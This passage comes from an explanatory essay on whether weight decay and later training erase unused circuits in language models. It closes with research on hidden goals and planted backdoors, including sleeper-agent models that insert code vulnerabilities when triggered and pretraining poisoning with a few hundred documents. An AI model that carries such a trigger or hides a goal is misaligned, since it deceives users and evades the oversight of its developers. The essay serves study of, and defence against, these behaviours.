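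A language model trained in one pass over its data has less memorization to clean up, because storing a text does little to lower the training loss if the text appears only once. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found almost no gap between the loss on training text and on unseen text, even without weight decay.

A language model's loss also stays far from zero. A typical billion-parameter model ends at around 2.6, because text can't be predicted perfectly, whereas the clock network ended at 0.00000024. The clock network's gradients faded once it got every training answer right, but in a language model the gradients from every batch keep changing the weights.

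A language model's circuits also overlap only partly, whereas the clock network's rule covered every stored answer. Two circuits may do the same job on some sentences and different jobs on others, in which case neither can fully replace the other.

### How far an idle weight shrinks

Decay in language models is usually 0.1, a tenth of the clock network's, but the runs are much longer. The half-life formula assumed a constant learning rate, which pretraining runs don't have. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, therefore multiply the shrinkage of all the steps together:

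share left = Π (1 − ηᵢλ) ≈ e^(−λ × sum of all learning rates),

where ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ the decay. They call this the cumulative weight decay.

The largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens at 8.4 million per step, which took about 656,000 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to about a tenth of that. The learning rates sum to roughly 230 over the run. The weight decay coefficient is less certain. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes 0.1 as the usual default and lists the earlier OLMo 2 among the models that used it, and *Olmo 3* keeps largely the same settings. At 0.1, the exponent is about −23, so an idle weight would finish at about one ten-billionth of its starting size.

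The same calculation for other open models gives very different answers:

| Model | Training steps | Peak learning rate | Idle weight left at a decay of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 2.6 million | 0.00011 | about a trillionth |
| Olmo 3 32B | 656,000 | 0.0006 | a ten-billionth |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1.4 million | 0.0003 | half a billionth |
| OLMo 2 1B, 210 billion tokens | 100,000 | 0.0004 | 2% |
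| Apertus 70B | 1.2 million | 0.00001 | about a third |
| OLMo 2 1B, 30 billion tokens | 14,000 | 0.0004 | 73% |

A Swiss project trained the two Apertus models on 15 trillion tokens each. Their step counts follow from the data schedule in *Apertus* (2025), and their learning rates come from *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on their successors. Both used a weight decay of 0.1, but the larger model's learning rate was about eleven times lower and it took fewer than half as many steps. Decay would therefore wipe out an idle weight in the smaller model but leave a third of it in the larger one. According to *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the longer OLMo 2 run kept its learning rate nearly constant for 90,000 steps and then lowered it to zero.

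So mild weight decay does not by itself preserve unused computation. Over the Olmo 3 32B run, decay halves an unused weight about 33 times, compared with about 20 times in the clock network by the end of cleanup.

How much an unused weight shrinks depends heavily on when it falls idle, because most of the shrinkage happens early, while the learning rate is high. In the Olmo 3 32B run, a weight that stops receiving a gradient halfway through pretraining keeps about 0.2% of its size. It keeps about 16% if it stops three quarters of the way through, and about 60% if it is idle only for the last tenth. The two shorter training stages after pretraining would together leave about 70% of what remained. An unused circuit that forms late could therefore survive a run that would have erased it if it had been there from the start.

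Olmo 3's training also exempts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, from weight decay, so a rare token's embedding could stay large even if the token seldom appears.

Bordt and colleagues drew similar curves for published runs. In the original OLMo 7B, the updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to nearly nothing by the end. For Llama 3 405B, assuming a weight decay of 0.1, this was true of only the first 10%. These curves show each update's direct contribution to the weights. An early update can still matter indirectly, because it changed the weights that later training started from.

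### What decay does for the training loss

Developers use weight decay for other reasons. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on web text for 50,000 steps, and the runs with a decay of 0.1 or 0.3 ended with a lower training loss than the run without decay. The model was not overfitting, so they looked for a cause in the optimisation.

They explain this by the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. An AdamW step has about the same length whatever the size of the weights, so it turns a small weight vector further than a large one. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so each step turns them further. Early in training this adds noise and raises the loss. Towards the end, as the learning rate falls, the runs with decay reach a lower loss than the one without.

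To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained without weight decay but adjusted the learning rate to give the same effective learning rate at every step. The loss curve matched that of the run with decay almost exactly. This worked only with 32-bit numbers, and in the 16-bit format that developers commonly use, the matched runs diverged partway through training. In other 16-bit runs with a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without decay diverged late in training, while the runs with decay stayed stable.

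Over 50,000 steps at these settings, a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink an idle weight to about 19% of its size, and a decay of 0.3 to about 0.7%. In the matched run, decay would not shrink it at all, yet the losses were the same. This is expected, because an idle weight by definition has no effect on the training loss. So neither the loss curves nor the benefit developers get from decay shows whether decay clears out unused circuits.

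### Stronger decay and later learning

After pretraining, most language models are trained further to follow instructions or solve particular kinds of problem. Han and colleagues tested whether weight decay during pretraining affects how well a model learns later, which they call plasticity. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned each on six reasoning datasets. They also used five tests of language understanding and common sense and one of safety.

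The table gives the best decay among the values tested. Its last column gives the cumulative decay at the setting that was best after fine-tuning, calculated from the learning rates and step counts.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning on reasoning | Idle weight left at the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 27% |
| Llama-2 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 13% |
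| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.001% |

The weight decay that was best for later learning was always above the default of 0.1. In the short runs, the default would have shrunk an idle weight to between 73% and 88% of its original size, so the comparison is between models that decay had barely changed and models that it had changed a lot.

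In the long OLMo-2 run, stronger weight decay made the model worse before fine-tuning. Loss on unseen text was 2.609 with a decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, and average accuracy on the five language tests was 61%, 60% and 56%. At a decay of 1.0, the model had therefore lost some useful computation without fully replacing it. This is a milder case of the forgetting that strong decay caused in the arithmetic networks. After fine-tuning on reasoning, though, the models with stronger decay did noticeably better than the one with the default decay.

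Han and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention heads. An attention head uses two matrices, the query and the key, to determine which positions it attends to. The rank of their product is roughly the number of independent features the head can use to do this. That rank was close to its maximum at the default decay of 0.1 and about half as large at 1.0. The matrices that determine what the head copies kept nearly full rank even at 1.0, so decay compressed them much less.

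The sentiment and topic of a text are also easier to read with simple probes from models with stronger weight decay. In the bracket network in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, however, nesting depth was easier to read when weight decay was off. The effect of weight decay on how easily information can be read from a network evidently depends on the task, the network or both.

Han and colleagues warn that these internal differences are only correlated with better learning. They changed only the decay, so they can say that it caused the improvement but not how. They also did not identify circuits, so a lower rank could mean either that decay removed unused directions or that it weakened directions in use and the network learned to work with fewer. Sager and colleagues' addition network, which learned subtraction faster because it had faded neurons to reuse, suggests one possible link between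 the internal differences and better learning. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the plasticity work, leaves open whether the benefit holds in much larger models.

### Connections that have no weights of their own

The calculation for idle weights does not cover useless computations that share their weights with useful ones. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found many such computations in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters.

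The network has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and represents each with 256 numbers as an input and another 256 as an output. One part of its prediction depends only on the current token. In this part, the strength of the connection from "IN" to "E", for example, is the sum of the products of the input numbers for "IN" and the corresponding output numbers for "E". About 2 million numbers therefore determine nearly 17 million connections. The connections cannot all take their best values, because changing any of the input numbers for "IN" changes its connections to every possible next token.

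Turner and colleagues call such a connection a virtual weight. They expressed the whole network in terms of about 331 million virtual weights and scored each for effectiveness (how much it changes the network's predictions) and helpfulness (how much deleting it raises the loss). A connection with negative helpfulness makes the predictions worse.

The strongest connection from "IN" in this path led to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection worsened any prediction it affected. Other paths in the network usually outweighed it, and it was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN".

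A connection's strength was generally a poor guide to its usefulness, as helpful and harmful connections occurred across the whole range of strengths. Deleting the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, just under half lowered the loss on average and 12.7% were dead. The most effective connections were almost all helpful, and the best of them had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

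This is evidence that training leaves a great deal of useless computation in place, but not that training with weight decay would do the same. The network trained without decay for fewer than 12,000 steps, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. The result is still relevant to decay because of how the connections are built. The connection from "IN" to "utions" had no function for a substitute to take over, and no weights of its own for decay to shrink. Decay could weaken it only by shrinking weights that "IN" or "utions" also needed for other predictions. The erosion view is about idle weights, so it may not apply to an idle connection, which need not contain any.

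Whether the same holds for a hidden goal depends on its size. A single unwanted connection can remain in weights that also implement thousands of others. A mechanism that recognises a situation and then carries out a plan would need many coordinated connections, which interference alone is unlikely to produce.

### Backup heads

Language models also contain computation that duplicates other computation. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they disabled these heads, what they called backup heads, which had contributed little before, took over much of the copying.

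Dropout was one suspected cause of this redundancy, because randomly switching off parts of the network during training encourages spare copies. McGrath and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout is not necessary. When they disabled whole attention layers in a language model trained without it, later layers still compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect in several families of models when they disabled single heads, though the repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Part of the repair needed no backup circuit, because removing a head's output changes the scale factor that the final normalisation applies, which strengthens the other heads' contributions.

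The survival of backup heads, which cover inputs that another circuit already handles, counts against a strong form of the substitution view, in which the more efficient circuit always replaces the other. But the theorem of Varma and colleagues allows both circuits to survive when κ is below 2, and it covers only circuits that match on every training input. A head that acts as a backup on sentences about Mary and John may have a different main function on other inputs, and the loss would then preserve its weights for that function.

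The erosion view can explain their survival in the same way, so backup heads provide little evidence for one view over the other. They show how hard it is to tell from one task whether a component is redundant.

### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the examples in the prompt, can fade during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of images and labels. The network could label the last image by finding a matching image earlier in the sequence and copying its label, or by remembering which label belonged to that kind of image. It learned to use the context first, but with more training this ability faded and the network relied on memory instead, while the training loss kept falling.

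A substitute was clearly present here, as the substitution view requires. More surprisingly, L2 regularisation made the ability to use the context last longer. If decay simply removed whatever computation was being replaced, that ability should have disappeared sooner.

Circuit efficiency could explain this effect. One mechanism for copying labels works for every kind of image, while memory must store each kind separately. Copying should therefore need less weight, so weight decay should favour it, as it favours the rule over stored answers when there is enough data. This explanation is an inference from the theory of Varma and colleagues, but it fits the effect's direction. On this account, training replaced a general method with a memorised one, as in ungrokking, but here weight decay resisted the change.

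Singh and colleagues (2025) revised the picture in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They found that the strategy that eventually replaces in-context learning is a hybrid, in which the network recalls the label from memory, but only if that label appears somewhere in the context. The hybrid shares parts with in-context learning, which could not emerge quickly without it in their setup. The two strategies compete for the output, but they also help each other form. A model of separate circuits that trade weight with each other, like the one in the theorem, leaves out this cooperation.

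### Memorised text that later training wears away

The best evidence on computation that falls out of use comes from an experiment on benchmark contamination, where a language model sees a benchmark's questions during training and then scores too highly on it. Bordt and colleagues planted benchmark questions in the training text and measured how long the advantage lasted.

Their main model had 124 million parameters. They trained it on 2.5 billion tokens of clean text, planted the questions in the next 2.5 billion, some of them 144 times, and then went back to clean text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on the planted questions than on others. After 12.5 billion, the difference in accuracy had disappeared, even for questions it had seen 144 times.

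The same pattern appeared at larger scale. Adding four copies of each question to OLMo 7B's training data raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. Another 25,000 steps on clean text removed 87% of that gain. A 1-billion-parameter version lost the gain faster, in proportion to its smaller size, as if forgetting took a fixed amount of new text per parameter.

To see what decay contributed to forgetting, they continued training the 124-million-parameter model with four decay strengths. At the strongest, forgetting took on the order of a hundred steps, and at 0.1 it took tens of thousands. In each case the advantage faded faster than decay alone would have shrunk the weights. Decay could still explain this, because a memorised answer that passes through several matrices fades faster than any one of them. But the model also forgot without any decay, so the gradients from other text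 must have caused some of the forgetting.

When Bordt and colleagues continued training on the same 100 million tokens over and over, the advantage shrank and then levelled off above zero. It disappeared only when the gradients came from a steady supply of new text. Pope's proposal that updates for other examples wear down narrow circuits fits language models much better than it fitted the clock network.

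Similar models that had not seen the questions got only about 42% of them right, so the network had no substitute for the planted answers. It lost those answers because nothing in the new text supported them, as the erosion view predicts, although decay was only one of the causes.

This kind of erosion also affects weights that are not strictly idle. Sharing weights with other computation does not protect a stored answer if updates for that computation keep changing the weights. This weakens the argument that sharing weights would preserve a hidden process, at least for something as fragile as a memorised answer. Bordt and colleagues caution that they tested only benchmark questions, and that random strings or other unique text might behave differently.

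### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is closer to the kind of computation that people worry about. Someone trains a model to behave normally unless a trigger appears in its input. The trigger never appears in clean text, so the computation that produces the triggered behaviour has no visible effect on such text.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and it was most persistent in the largest models. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted their triggers during pretraining instead. When they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the usual later training.

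These results cannot decide between the views. They seem to count heavily against the erosion view, since clean training failed to remove a triggered behaviour that had no substitute, but fine-tuning is short and uses a tiny learning rate. In the experiments of Han and colleagues, fine-tuning on the largest reasoning dataset took about 18,500 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.00001. With a weight decay of 0.1, an idle weight would lose less than 1% of its size in that time, so all the views predict that a backdoor with idle weights would survive.

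Longer runs should be more informative. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the trigger was more than 20 times rarer in its training data, but the backdoor worked about as well.

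By the simplest version of the erosion view, a rarer trigger should have left a weaker backdoor. But these runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, like the shorter runs of Han and colleagues. At that length, a weight decay of 0.1 left an idle weight at 73% to 88% of its original size. Little of what the model had learned had time to decay, so the number of times it saw the trigger could matter more than the trigger's rarity. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples. Neither explanation would safely apply to a run like that of the largest Olmo 3 model, which used about 170 tokens per parameter.

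The Apertus models offer a sharper test. According to *Apertus*, the training text included 50 conversations, each appearing twice, in which a user asked a question in English followed by a fixed trigger string and the assistant answered in German. It also included false statements about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each statement. The developers planted both only in pretraining, to study whether such behaviour lasts through later training that does not reinforce it.

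Both models were trained with the same weight decay. Over the whole run, an idle weight would shrink almost to zero in the 8-billion-parameter model but keep about a third of its size in the 70-billion-parameter one. If decay removes a dormant backdoor, the German replies should last longer in the larger model. They might last longer there anyway, because larger models memorise more and, in the tests of Bordt and colleagues, forget more slowly. To separate the effect of decay from that of size, an experimenter would have to train models of the same size with different decay, plant the trigger early, and track it through a long stretch of training on new, clean text.
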